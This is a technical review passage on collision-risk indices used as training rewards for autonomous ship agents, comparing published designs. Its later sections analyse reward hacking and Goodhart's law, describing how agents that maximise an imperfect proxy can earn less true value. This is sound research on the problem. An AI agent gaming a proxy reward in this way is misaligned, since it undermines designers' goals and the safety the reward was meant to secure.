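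They also object that the measure assumes constant thrust and turning force along each of the 121 trajectories until the time limit, whereas a real agent could turn one way and then correct itself. Some trajectories that count as collisions would therefore be harmless in practice.

Getting the information the method needs can be a larger obstacle than the computing time. A designer knows how the own ship handles, at least in simulation, but AIS messages don't describe how other ships handle, and Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska warn that this is hard to estimate from a ship's dimensions. The manoeuvre count is therefore difficult to apply to recorded traffic, where it could otherwise be an alternative to the simpler measures.

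### Evidence from recorded traffic

Collisions are too rare to provide much data on which measure best predicts them. Rawson and Brito's *A Critique of the Use of Domain Analysis for Spatial Collision Risk* names this as the main difficulty in testing the measures on thousands of real encounters. Many researchers use near misses instead, as Rawson and Brito note in *Developing contextually aware ship domains using machine learning*. But a near miss is itself defined by a domain or a limit on DCPA, so such a test can end up comparing one formula with another.

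*AIS-LLM* (2025) describes a language model that predicts ship movements and collision risk from AIS data recorded off the Norwegian coast, and it reports significantly smaller errors than existing methods. The "ground truth" for risk is an index calculated from DCPA, TCPA, relative bearing and speed ratio. The small errors show that the model can reproduce the index, but not whether the index tracks danger.

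Celik (2026), in *Integrating geometric and causation probability approaches into DBN*, compares rival models more directly. The new model, a network of linked probabilities, sorts encounters into five levels of risk. In simulations, it outperforms traditional collision risk indices, particularly in complex encounters and when ships manoeuvre aggressively. *A novel arena-based collision avoidance behavior analysis method for autonomous ships* (2025) uses AIS data to check a method for deciding when a ship must manoeuvre, a purpose closer to that of the manoeuvre count.

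Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska describe Yoo's study of 2014 traffic in the South Sea of Korea, which found that areas with many near misses also tended to have many reported collisions. Yoo counted a near miss when DCPA was below 0.1 nautical miles, TCPA was below three minutes and the ships were less than 0.3 nautical miles apart. Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska also cite a warning from another study that the link between domain violations and collisions may be weak for some types of ship and some waters.

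Even a strong correlation between areas would be only limited support for using the measure as a reward, because it could arise from busy waters having more of both. An agent needs a measure that ranks the manoeuvres open to it within a single encounter, and a map of dangerous waters does not test whether a measure can do this.

Published methods are also hard to compare because, as Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska found, none of the near-miss papers they reviewed gave sample encounters together with the method's result for each.

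### Three encounters compared

To show how the measures differ, the table applies them all to the same encounters. Both ships are 320 m tankers with the asymmetric domain described above, and the own ship travels at 7 m/s. In the head-on case, the target ship approaches at 7 m/s from 6,000 m. In the parallel case, it is 400 m to starboard on the same course and at the same speed. In the overtaking case, it is 2,000 m directly ahead, on the same course at 4 m/s.

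The last row uses a simplified version of the manoeuvre count. The own ship can choose any course up to 60° to either side, turns to it instantly and keeps its speed. The ships count as colliding if their centres ever come within 320 m of each other.

| Measure | Head-on, 6,000 m | Parallel, 400 m | Overtaking, 2,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCPA | 0 m | 400 m by convention | 0 m |
| TCPA | 429 s | 0 by convention | 667 s |
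| Degree of violation, own ship's domain | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Time to violation, own ship's domain | 360 s | Already inside | 347 s |
| Degree of violation, target ship's domain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Time to violation, target ship's domain | 360 s | Never | 560 s |
| Domains overlap | In 291 s | Now | In 240 s |
| Share of courses that lead to a collision | 10% | 50% | 7% |

The parallel encounter is the least dangerous by DCPA and both degrees of violation, but by far the most dangerous by manoeuvre count. The parallel ships will never meet on their present courses, but any turn to starboard within the 60° range leads to a collision. In the other two encounters, the ships will collide if nobody acts, but a turn of just over 6° is enough to avoid collision in the head-on case, and about 4° in the overtaking case.

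Researchers disagree about which ranking is right. Szlapczynski and Szlapczynska regard even small distances as relatively safe on nearly parallel courses, because a collision is harder to avoid when courses cross at a large angle. Their view is reasonable if both ships steer steadily. The manoeuvre count is more cautious because it includes turns that a ship steering steadily would never make.

The manoeuvre count also depends on which manoeuvres the designer includes. Narrowing the range of courses from 60° to 30° on either side doubles the share to 20% in the head-on case and 13% in the overtaking case, but leaves it at 50% for the parallel ships. If the designer also excludes turns to port, the share for the parallel ships becomes 100% when the neighbour is to starboard and 0% when it is to port. The manoeuvre count then depends on the neighbour's side in the same way as the asymmetric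 domain, but more strongly.

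## How a composite risk index becomes a reward

Closest-approach forecasts, ship domains and manoeuvre counts can rank the same encounters differently, so many designers combine several factors. A collision risk index (CRI) scores each factor and merges the scores into one number, usually between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues trace the idea to Kearon's 1979 formula and find that newer indices tend to include more factors.

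Two ship-steering agents from 2021 and 2022 show how a composite risk index becomes a reward. Newer designs exist, but the designers of these two published their formulas in detail, and one team also described what it had to change before its agent behaved well.

### Scoring each target ship

Larsen and colleagues trained an agent to steer a simulated supply ship along a planned route past islands and other ships by controlling its thrust and turning force. Their risk index uses *membership functions*, curves that each turn one factor into a danger score from 0 to 1. Engineers call this method fuzzy evaluation because it grades danger by degrees instead of sorting ships into safe and unsafe.

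The DCPA score is 1 up to 320 m and 0 from 1,500 m. Between those limits it is

u_DCPA = ((1,500 − DCPA)/1,180)²

Halfway between the limits, at 910 m, the score is 0.25. Larsen and colleagues had considered a sine-shaped curve from earlier work, but it gave high scores over such a wide range that it outweighed the other factors. The agent learned better with the steeper curve.

The TCPA score has the same squared shape. Its time limits are distances divided by the relative speed of the two ships. Since TCPA is also a distance divided by the relative speed, the speed cancels out. The score is really another measure of distance, and if both ships doubled their speed, the whole index would stay the same, although the crews would have half as long to react. (This follows from the published formula on paper. Larsen and colleagues describe TCPA as the measure of urgency.)

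Three more scores complete the index:

- The distance score is 1 within eight own-ship lengths and 0 beyond 18.
- The bearing score is 1 for a target ship between 22.5° to port and 45° to starboard of the bow. It falls to 0 at 90° on the port side, but only at 180° on the starboard side.
- The approach score is the target ship's speed towards the own ship divided by its total speed. It is 1 if the target ship is heading straight for the own ship and −1 if it is heading straight away.

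The index is a weighted sum with a floor at zero:

CRI = max(0, 0.3√(u_DCPA × u_TCPA) + 0.2u_bearing + 0.3u_distance + 0.2u_approach)

Because the index multiplies the DCPA and TCPA scores, a forecast collision adds little to the total while the target ship is still far away. The index adds the other scores, so a high score on one can make up for a low score on another.

The table shows the contributions for four target ships, each 1,000 m away and on an exact collision course. The own ship is assumed to be 80 m long and, in the crossings, to travel at the same speed as the target and at right angles to its course.

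| Encounter | Closest approach | Bearing | Distance | Approach | CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Crossing from starboard | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Crossing from port | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Overtaking a slower ship | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.09 | −0.20 | 0.22 |

The head-on and crossing values agree with the COLREGs, since the index is higher where the own ship has to give way. The overtaking value conflicts with them, because an overtaking ship must also keep clear, but its index is only about a third of the head-on value. The index does not account for closing speed, so a slower approach cannot justify the lower value.

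### From index to penalty

At every step, Larsen and colleagues multiply the index by 10 for each target ship within the 1,500 m sensor range and add the results. The head-on ship in the table costs the agent 6.2 points. The full reward is

reward = λ × route reward − (1 − λ) × obstacle penalties − a constant

The route reward is higher when the agent moves quickly along the planned route and stays close to it. The obstacle penalties include a separate term for land. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much progress counts relative to danger, so the factor of 10 can't be interpreted by itself. A collision replaces the whole sum with a fixed penalty.

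The agent's sensors divide its surroundings into nine sectors. For each sector, the agent receives a measure of free distance and the velocity of the nearest moving obstacle. It never receives the index itself. If two ships are in the same sector, the agent is penalized for both but receives the velocity of only the nearer one.

### What the repairs imply

The published index includes an approach score, which the team added later to deter crossing ahead. The score is 0.2 for a ship directly ahead of a target ship's bow and −0.2 for one directly astern, a difference worth four penalty points per step before the λ weighting. The original index, like DCPA, probably did too little to distinguish the two positions.

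Larsen and colleagues made the approach score a ratio so that differences in speed between target ships would not distort it. They acknowledge that crossing ahead of a faster ship is more dangerous, but leave that out of scope.

The team also changed the distance score. Its outer limit originally depended on the target ship's bearing, following a formula by Davis that reaches 4.4 times as far at 19° to starboard as in the opposite direction. The team found that this gave the agent too small a penalty for approaching ships on some bearings. Some close approaches were therefore probably scored as nearly harmless, although the team does not report how often the agent made them. The team then made the limit the same for all bearings and relied on the bearing score to favour the correct side.

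The team's last fix was to change the weights. They started with values from the literature, which emphasise DCPA and TCPA, and then gave more weight to bearing, distance and approach speed "to achieve the desired behavior". DCPA and TCPA together account for only 0.3 of the total weight in the final index, compared with more than 0.81 in a 2016 index that Yang and colleagues describe.

This is indirect evidence that an index designed to assess risk can be a poor training signal. Larsen and colleagues chose the final weights because the agent steered well with them, not because they predicted collisions. The agent's good behaviour therefore shows that the index works for training, but gives little evidence about whether an index value of 0.6 is twice as dangerous as 0.3.

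### Testing the agent

The 100% success rates mentioned earlier come from head-on encounters, crossings from starboard and crossings from port. The team varied the target ship's starting angle and course by up to 5°. An agent that failed 3% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 100 trials of one encounter type.

The three encounters did not include overtaking, where the index looks weakest in theory. The port crossing is a limited test of the rules because the target ship has to give way and Rule 17 governs the own ship. The team had set out to cover only Rules 14 to 16.

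The team also ran the agent through three simulations of Norwegian coastal waters with recorded traffic. One was a fjord crossing about 12 km wide, one a narrow entrance with traffic in both directions, and one an area with hundreds of small islands. The agent found its way through all three, but Larsen and colleagues state in the journal version of the paper that they did not assess whether it complied with the COLREGs there.

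The evaluation covers only the agent trained on the final index. Without a second agent trained on, say, distance alone, it is impossible to tell how much of the good behaviour is due to the composite index.

### Taking the larger of two risks

In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, Waltz and Okhrin avoid a weighted sum. Their agent steers a simulated 320 m tanker by changing the rudder angle every three seconds. Their risk number, CR, is 1 if a target ship is inside the own ship's domain, which has the same asymmetric shape as the tanker domain in the previous section. Otherwise it is the larger of two terms:

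CR = max(CR_CPA, CR_ED)

The closest-approach term, for a target ship that has not yet passed, is

CR_CPA = exp(−(DCPA′ + 1.5 × TCPA)/1,609)

DCPA′ is the part of the forecast passing distance outside the domain, in metres, and TCPA is in seconds. One second therefore counts as much as 1.5 metres. A ship forecast to enter the domain in ten minutes scores 0.57.

The distance term depends only on where the ships are now:

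CR_ED = exp(−(distance outside the domain)/1,111)

Waltz and Okhrin added the distance term because of nearly parallel courses. Suppose a target ship is 400 m to port and has turned 1° towards the own ship. The time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) is 55 minutes, so the closest-approach term is only 0.05. If the target ship turns 15° instead, that term jumps to 0.82. The distance term is 0.93 in both cases, so the collision risk (CR) stays high.

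Taking the larger value prevents a reassuring forecast from cancelling out a dangerous distance, which can happen in a weighted sum. The drawback is that the smaller term has no effect. In this example, the agent's risk number is the same whether the neighbour turns 1° or 15° towards it.

### The bow-crossing factor

To discourage the agent from crossing ahead of other ships, Waltz and Okhrin multiply DCPA′ by a factor that depends on the own ship's bearing from the target ship at the closest point of approach. The factor is 0.2 directly ahead of the target ship and rises to 1 at 30° to either side. Passing 1,000 m outside the domain directly ahead of a ship therefore counts as passing 200 m outside it. With five minutes to go, this raises the closest-approach term from 0.41 to 0.67.

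They saw no undesirable bow crossings in their multi-ship tests and take this as a sign that the factor helped. The geometry suggests a more limited role. When two ships with equal speeds cross, the angle at the closest point is half the difference between their courses. In a right-angle crossing this angle is 45°, outside the 30° limit, so the factor stays at 1 even if the own ship passes ahead. The factor can differ from 1 only when the courses are within 60° of each other.

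The factor also has no effect if the forecast pass is inside the domain, because DCPA′ is then already zero. Waltz and Okhrin also build the COLREGs explicitly into the reward, which may explain part of the behaviour they credit to the factor. Training an agent without the factor would show how much it contributes.

### The starboard loops

Waltz and Okhrin tested the agent on 24 encounters with a single target ship, called the Around the Clock problems, and on the 22 Imazu problems, a standard set with up to three target ships. The agent reached its goal every time, and no target ship entered the agent's domain. A method that treats other ships as sources of repelling force collided in Imazu cases 19 and 21. A method based on velocity obstacles did better, but crossed ahead of target ships in cases 4, 6 and 13.

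In Imazu cases 4, 10, 11, 13 and 16, the trained agent unexpectedly made a long, looping turn to starboard that let another ship pass, then continued towards its goal. It made similar turns in the first six single-ship encounters. These loops can be interpreted in three ways.

Waltz and Okhrin call the loop an advanced manoeuvre and credit the design of their neural network, which processes a varying number of ships and remembers recent observations. An earlier agent by Sawada and others made such a turn only in case 4, and they attributed the turn to smooth rudder control. Waltz and Okhrin's agent chooses from a fixed list of rudder changes, so smooth control is evidently not necessary. But the two agents also differ in their learning algorithms and inputs, so the comparison does not show that the network is responsible.

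The loops could also be an artefact of the reward. The domain reaches three times as far to starboard as to port, so the agent is penalised less when it keeps other ships on its port side. The COLREGs also call for starboard turns in head-on encounters and when another ship crosses from starboard. Both could explain why the loops go to starboard, but neither explains why the agent makes a loop when a smaller turn might be enough.

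A third explanation is that the agent cannot slow down. All ships in the single-ship tests run their propellers at a constant 1.8 revolutions per second, and the agent controls only the rudder. An officer who needs to let another ship pass can reduce speed, as Rule 8 allows. Larsen and colleagues' agent, which controls its thrust, learned to slow down and pass astern.

The published starting positions help distinguish between these explanations. Eight of the 22 Imazu cases include a target ship converging from port, and all five loops occur in those eight. The single-ship tests fit the same pattern. In the first six, the target ship also comes from port, on a course 14° to 86° to the right of the own ship's.

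Under the COLREGs, a ship on the own ship's port side should usually give way, but the simulated ships never do, so the own ship must avoid the collision alone. Rule 17 discourages it from turning to port for a ship on that side, and a small turn to starboard can leave the two ships sailing side by side, as happened with the repelling-force method in the first four single-ship tests. A loop uses up time while avoiding both the discouraged port turn and sailing side by side.

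Waltz and Okhrin's encounter classification has no rule for part of this group. It counts a ship as crossing from port only if the courses differ by at least 67.5°. A target ship converging from port at 45° and at the same speed fits neither that category nor overtaking. Case 4 is this encounter, and cases 10, 13 and 16 each include a port-side ship at a similarly narrow angle.

However, constant speed alone does not make a loop necessary. Waltz and Okhrin also held speed constant for the velocity-obstacle method, which generally found short paths without collisions. Those paths crossed ahead of a target ship in cases 4 and 13, but Waltz and Okhrin report no such crossing in cases 10, 11 and 16.

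The agent therefore most likely loops because it cannot slow down, the other ships never give way, and the reward discourages crossing ahead. A loop is a reasonable solution under those conditions, which partly supports the interpretation that it shows skill. But a real tanker would rarely face all three conditions at once, and other crews might find a full turn hard to interpret. Retraining the agent with control of its engine would test this explanation directly.

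The agent kept every ship outside its domain, and there is no evidence that it gave up safety for a better score, so the loops are not a demonstrated exploit.

Waltz and Okhrin also tested the agent in encounters among four and eight ships, all steered by copies of it. Every ship turned right, passed the others safely and reached the opposite side, although the agent had trained with at most three target ships, all sailing straight. This is encouraging, but copies share the same habits, so a ship whose crew turns left or waits would be a harder test.

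### Objections to composite indices

Yang and colleagues raise several objections to collision risk indices in general, and the two agents illustrate most of them.

One problem is that the factors have no common scale. A designer who adds DCPA and TCPA has to decide, as Kearon did, how many metres count as equal to one second. Waltz and Okhrin use 1.5. They say that designers can adjust the constants to make an agent more or less cautious, so the constants reflect a preference as well as a measurement. Membership functions avoid mixing units by turning each factor into a score, but the designer still has to choose the limits of each curve.

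Weights are another problem because published values differ. Yang and colleagues compare Nguyen's 2018 index, which gives TCPA five times the weight of DCPA, with Zhao's 2016 index, mentioned above, which gives DCPA a weight of 0.4535 and TCPA 0.3604.

Suppose ship A scores 0.9 for DCPA and 0.2 for TCPA, while ship B scores 0.2 and 0.9. With Zhao's weights, A is slightly more dangerous, at 0.48 to 0.42. With Nguyen's ratio, applied to these two factors alone, B is far more dangerous, at 0.78 to 0.32. Agents trained on the two indices could therefore learn to prioritize different ships.

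Schemes also grade the final score differently. Nguyen calls for immediate action at scores of 0.667 or higher, while another scheme rates scores from 0.4 to 0.7 as moderate risk.

The method of combining scores is also largely a matter of choice, and although each method here has a rationale, none follows from collision data. Yang and colleagues prefer to multiply DCPA and TCPA rather than add them, because a weighted sum can overstate the danger of ships that are close but unlikely to collide. Larsen and colleagues multiply these two and add the rest, while Waltz and Okhrin add distance and time inside an exponential and then take a maximum.

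Most indices ignore how well a ship can manoeuvre. The simulations by Huang and van Gelder showed how much manoeuvrability matters even when DCPA and TCPA are fixed. Larsen and colleagues include the own ship's length, but not its turning or stopping ability. Waltz and Okhrin chose their constants for one tanker and advise changing them for other ships.

Yang and colleagues wrote with alarms and traffic monitoring in mind, where an index mainly has to sort ships into a few levels of danger. A reward has to do more than sort, because training responds to small differences between values, including those that come only from the designer's choice of curve or weight.

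### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use weighted indices. In *COLREGs-compliant ship collision avoidance strategy based on proximal policy optimization algorithm*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide DCPA by a safe distance and TCPA by a safe time, which removes the units. They then convert each ratio into an exponential risk score and add the two scores with weights. Two of the researchers, Yang and Wang, had called weighted addition relatively rough in their 2023 paper.

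The reward uses less of the index than the description suggests. The DCPA reward, as printed, is +1 if DCPA is above zero and −1 otherwise, so it does not distinguish a near miss from a wide pass. Complying with the COLREGs earns 500 points and reaching the goal earns 1,000.

The tests consist of one route past fixed obstacles, one crossing and one head-on encounter. In the crossing, the printed coordinates show the target ship approaching from port, so it should give way under Rule 15, but Zhao and colleagues present the own ship as the one that must give way. They did not train a comparison agent without the risk index, arguing that it would tend to steer unsafely, although the comparison would have tested that claim. In future work, they plan to compare their agent with other controllers and test the influence of the COLREGs reward.

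Other recent designs use fewer factors. *Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation* multiplies just two scores:

(1 − DCPA/safe distance) × (1 − |TCPA|/15 minutes)

Each score ranges from 0 to 1, and multiplying them removes the need for weights. But because the formula ignores the sign of TCPA, a ship that passed five minutes ago counts as much as one that will pass in five minutes. Both older designs had corrected this fault. The formula also averages over all target ships, so adding a harmless ship lowers the average.

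Zhang and colleagues keep the squared curve for DCPA and count only ships that have not yet passed. Urgency has a limited role, because a pass forecast for the end of the 12-second horizon still receives half the penalty of an immediate one at the same distance. They also add a safety filter that can change the trained agent's actions.

Pham and colleagues drop DCPA and TCPA altogether. Their penalty compares the present distance d with a required margin m:

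penalty = (1 − d/m)² if d is less than m, and 0 otherwise

The margin is at least 50 m and grows with the size of the ships. It is also at least the distance by which the ships would close in 60 seconds. For ships closing at 14 m/s, the margin is 840 m and the penalty at a distance of 420 m is 0.25. Moderately sized ships closing at 2 m/s incur no penalty at that distance. The penalty therefore depends strongly on closing speed, which cancels out of the index of Larsen and colleagues.

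| Design | Danger term | Several target ships | Ships that have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and colleagues | Weighted sum of four scores | Added | Closest-approach score fades within 320 m |
| *Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation* | DCPA score × TCPA score | Averaged | Count the same as approaching ships |
| Zhang and colleagues | Squared DCPA score × time factor | Added | Ignored |
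| Pham and colleagues | Squared shortfall in distance | Only the worst counts | Count while inside the margin |

Some designers do not use a risk index. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* applies one fixed penalty for violating a formal version of the COLREGs and another when the protected zones around two ships overlap. *Sim2Sea* (2026) reports that most work combining ship control with navigation bases its rewards on velocity obstacles or the COLREGs.

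Other work changes the measure of danger. An abstract in the OMAE ocean engineering conference session *AI Driven Autonomous Navigation, Collision Avoidance & Optimization* describes a risk measure based on the rate of approach, which it presents as smoother and more reliable than closest-approach measures. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Collision Avoidance for Ships in Realistic Physical Environments* (Ding, Meng and colleagues, 2026) combines a hexagonal ship domain with a measure of current distance. It reports that its best agent had safer trajectories, better compliance and "lower minimum distances" than the alternatives. A lower minimum distance normally means a closer pass, so it is unclear why this counts as an improvement.

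*Navigating the Trade-Offs* (2025) quantitatively analyzes how different reward functions balance fast arrival against collision avoidance. Such work is needed because the designs above differ in their ships, traffic and tests as well as their rewards. A lower collision rate in one of them could come from a better danger term, easier traffic or a more agile ship.

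## Why maximising an imperfect measure opens a gap

Designers choose a danger measure because it tracks safety in the encounters they know. For ships with ordinary crews, an encounter with a larger forecast passing distance is usually safer. Training then changes how the ship behaves, and the measure may not track safety under the new behaviour.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour. For ships, this could be recorded traffic. The paper calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

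In one test, Laidlaw and colleagues used a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. They trained the automated cars to maximise average speed, which goes with shorter commutes under human-like driving. After training, the correlation broke down and commutes were longer than under the base policy. They observed the same pattern in trained agents in three other realistic settings, including blood glucose control. A good correlation between a risk index and danger in recorded traffic would therefore be weak evidence that the index is safe to maximise.

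### Four ways the relationship breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The mildest form is *regressional*. Any imperfect score is the true value plus some error, so picking the highest score also picks favourable errors. Suppose an agent compares manoeuvres by their forecast passing distance. The true distances and the forecast errors both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 200 m and 100 m. A manoeuvre forecast to pass 500 m farther than average will then pass only about 400 m farther, because 200²/(200² + 100²) is 0.8. The choice is still good, but less good than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

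*Extremal* failures occur when pursuing a high score takes the ship into conditions where the old relationship between score and safety no longer holds. In a channel, wider passes are safer as long as there is deep water on both sides. An agent that keeps widening them will eventually reach the edge, where DCPA is still improving but the ship is about to run aground. A simplification can fail in the same way. Constant-velocity forecasts work well for ships that seldom turn but poorly for an agent that turns every few seconds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional failures to interpolation and extremal ones to extrapolation, and describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

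In a *causal* failure, the designer acts on the measure without affecting whatever made it informative. Suppose crews that keep a good lookout leave plenty of room when passing other ships and also react quickly when one turns unexpectedly. In recorded traffic, wide passes would then be a sign of quick reactions. But an agent trained to pass widely would learn to do that without learning to react quickly.

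*Adversarial* failures involve someone else with different goals. If a port charged shipping companies for every domain violation and calculated each domain from the ship's reported length, a company could cut its bill by understating its ships' lengths. Manheim and Garrabrant call this pattern the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. Reinforcement learning resembles the cobra effect because the designer makes the measure the agent's goal, so the agent needs no hostile purpose of its own.

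### How large the errors can get

Heavy optimisation of an imperfect measure can be useless or harmful, depending partly on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these cases the weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law, and prove that the distribution of extreme errors determines which one applies.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that depend on the goal. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising the goal, as in the passing-distance example, but the correlation between score and goal among the top scores fades to zero. They also construct a case in which large errors are common and tend to occur where the goal is low, so selecting for higher scores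 drives the goal towards its minimum.

TCPA is very sensitive to measurement error on nearly parallel courses, and its errors can be heavy-tailed. When the error in the measured velocity is larger than the relative velocity, the probability of a measured TCPA above some large value t shrinks only as 1/t². Doubling t reduces that probability to about a quarter, whereas the tail of a bell curve shrinks far faster. An agent that preferred long TCPAs would therefore often be choosing measurement errors. This is a theoretical derivation. Most risk indices run from 0 to 1, which limits the damage from any single error.

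### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, take a stricter approach that does not refer to ordinary behaviour. Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

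Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, since no choice of rooms scores higher on it than another while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy can therefore sometimes safely omit part of what the owner values, but a small difference in what it omits can make it hackable.

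Randomness makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose a ship can pass another at 300, 500 or 700 m, and the proxy gives 1 point for any pass of at least 500 m.

| Behaviour | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Always 300 m | 0 | 0 |
| Always 500 m | 6 | 1 |
| Always 700 m | 10 | 1 |
| 700 m in 80% of encounters, 300 m in 20% | 8 | 0.8 |

The proxy never reverses the true order of the three fixed behaviours, although it ties two of them. Allowing the mixed behaviour makes the two rewards hackable, because always passing at 500 m scores higher than the mixed behaviour on the proxy but has a lower true value.

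The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this to any set of policies that includes every small adjustment of the action probabilities around at least one policy. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not avoid this result, because the restricted set still meets the theorem's condition.

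The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A simulated ship's position and speed vary continuously, and a neural network cannot adjust its behaviour in every situation independently. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the agents described earlier, although there is no apparent reason why they would avoid the problem.

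Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for any finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result by adding a condition that fails only if the policies' visit frequencies all lie on a single line.

The definition also counts reversals that hardly matter. In the table, an agent that maximises the proxy passes at 500 or 700 m, and neither is a disaster. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and Laidlaw and colleagues object that almost no realistic proxy could satisfy it.

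### Imperfect simulators

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result from rewards to simulators. Even with a perfect reward, a simulator that differs from reality will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks them all correctly or rates them all equal. The result requires the same conditions on the set of policies. It matters for ship agents because many of them train in simulators where the target ships never turn.

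The paper also calculates how accurate a simulator must be to rule out large reversals. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. To guarantee that no policy scores more than 1 point above another in the simulator but more than 1 point below it in reality, the simulator's probabilities for the next situation may be wrong by at most about 0.01%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 1.2%. If real ships begin an unexpected turn in even 1% of steps in some situation, a simulator without such turns has an error about 100 times the stricter limit.

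The limit is a worst-case guarantee. A simulator that misses it may still produce a safe agent.

### The geometry of policies

The results so far show that reversals happen. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why training so often improves the true result at first and then makes it worse.

They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. These visit frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. Each corner is a policy without randomness. A policy's return is the sum of its visit frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so each reward function has one fixed direction in which return increases fastest. The angle between the directions for the proxy and the true reward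 measures how much the two rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

A single decision with three actions shows what happens. The own ship meets a crossing ship and can pass ahead of it, pass astern or hold course. Suppose the true values of these actions are 0.6, 1 and 0, with passing ahead worth less than passing astern because it leaves less room for error. The proxy, based on DCPA, gives them 1, 0.8 and 0, because passing ahead happens to give a slightly wider pass than passing astern. The policies form a triangle with one action at each corner, and the agent starts in the middle.

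| Stage of training | Pass ahead | Pass astern | Hold course | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Edge of the triangle | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

At first the agent moves straight in the proxy's uphill direction. Mostly it holds course less often, and because holding course scores poorly under both rewards, both rise. When the probability of holding course reaches zero, the path hits the edge of the triangle and has to bend. The agent can then raise the proxy only by replacing passes astern with passes ahead, which lowers the true value.

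In larger problems the path hits many sides and bends at each one. Any bend can send it in a direction that lowers the true reward, and the risk grows as training continues. With only two actions, the triangle would shrink to a line, so the path could not bend and the true value would either rise or fall along its whole length.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial problems, such as grids and random networks of situations, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. The drop tended to be larger when the angle was wider, and smaller when the agent gave little weight to the future. The percentage depends on how they generated the problems, so it is not an estimate for ships.

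### When to stop training

The geometry leads to a stopping rule. The designer first sets an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop before the first step for which

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × steepest possible gain

Distance here is measured between the visit frequencies before and after the step, and the steepest possible gain is also per unit of this distance. Once the proxy is rising this slowly, further training would lower at least one true reward within the angle θ.

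In the crossing example, the angle is about 34° after subtracting each reward's average over the three actions. The steepest possible gain is 0.75 per unit of distance, so the limit is 0.56 × 0.75, or 0.42. The proxy gains 0.75 per unit on the first leg of the path, which is above the limit, so training continues. Along the edge it gains 0.14 per unit, which is below the limit, so training stops when it reaches the edge, with a true value of 0.78 instead of 0.60.

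The rule can also stop training too early. If the true values had been 1, 0.5 and 0, it would have stopped at the same point, again with a true value of 0.78, although further training would have reached 1. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of problem.

The guarantee also depends on the angle θ. In the example, a designer who believed the angle was below about 11° would have let training continue to the end. Estimating the angle requires an independent way to judge true safety, such as expert ratings of complete encounters, but a risk index is meant to replace such ratings.

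### Blind spots in a score built from parts

The angle describes a whole reward with one number and does not show which behaviour the reward misses. For that, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, apply the chain rule from calculus to driving scores, and the same calculation works for a collision risk index. If D is a behaviour, c the part of the score that measures it and S the total, then, with everything else fixed,

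∂S/∂D = ∂S/∂c × dc/dD

The first factor is how much the total changes when the part changes, and the second is how much the part changes when the behaviour changes. If either is zero, the behaviour can change without affecting the score.

In the index of Larsen and colleagues, DCPA and TCPA contribute 0.3√(u_DCPA × u_TCPA). When DCPA is 910 m and both scores are 0.25, the index changes by 0.15 per unit of u_DCPA, and u_DCPA changes by −0.00085 per metre of DCPA. The index therefore changes by −0.00013 per metre, so passing 100 m wider lowers it by about 0.013.

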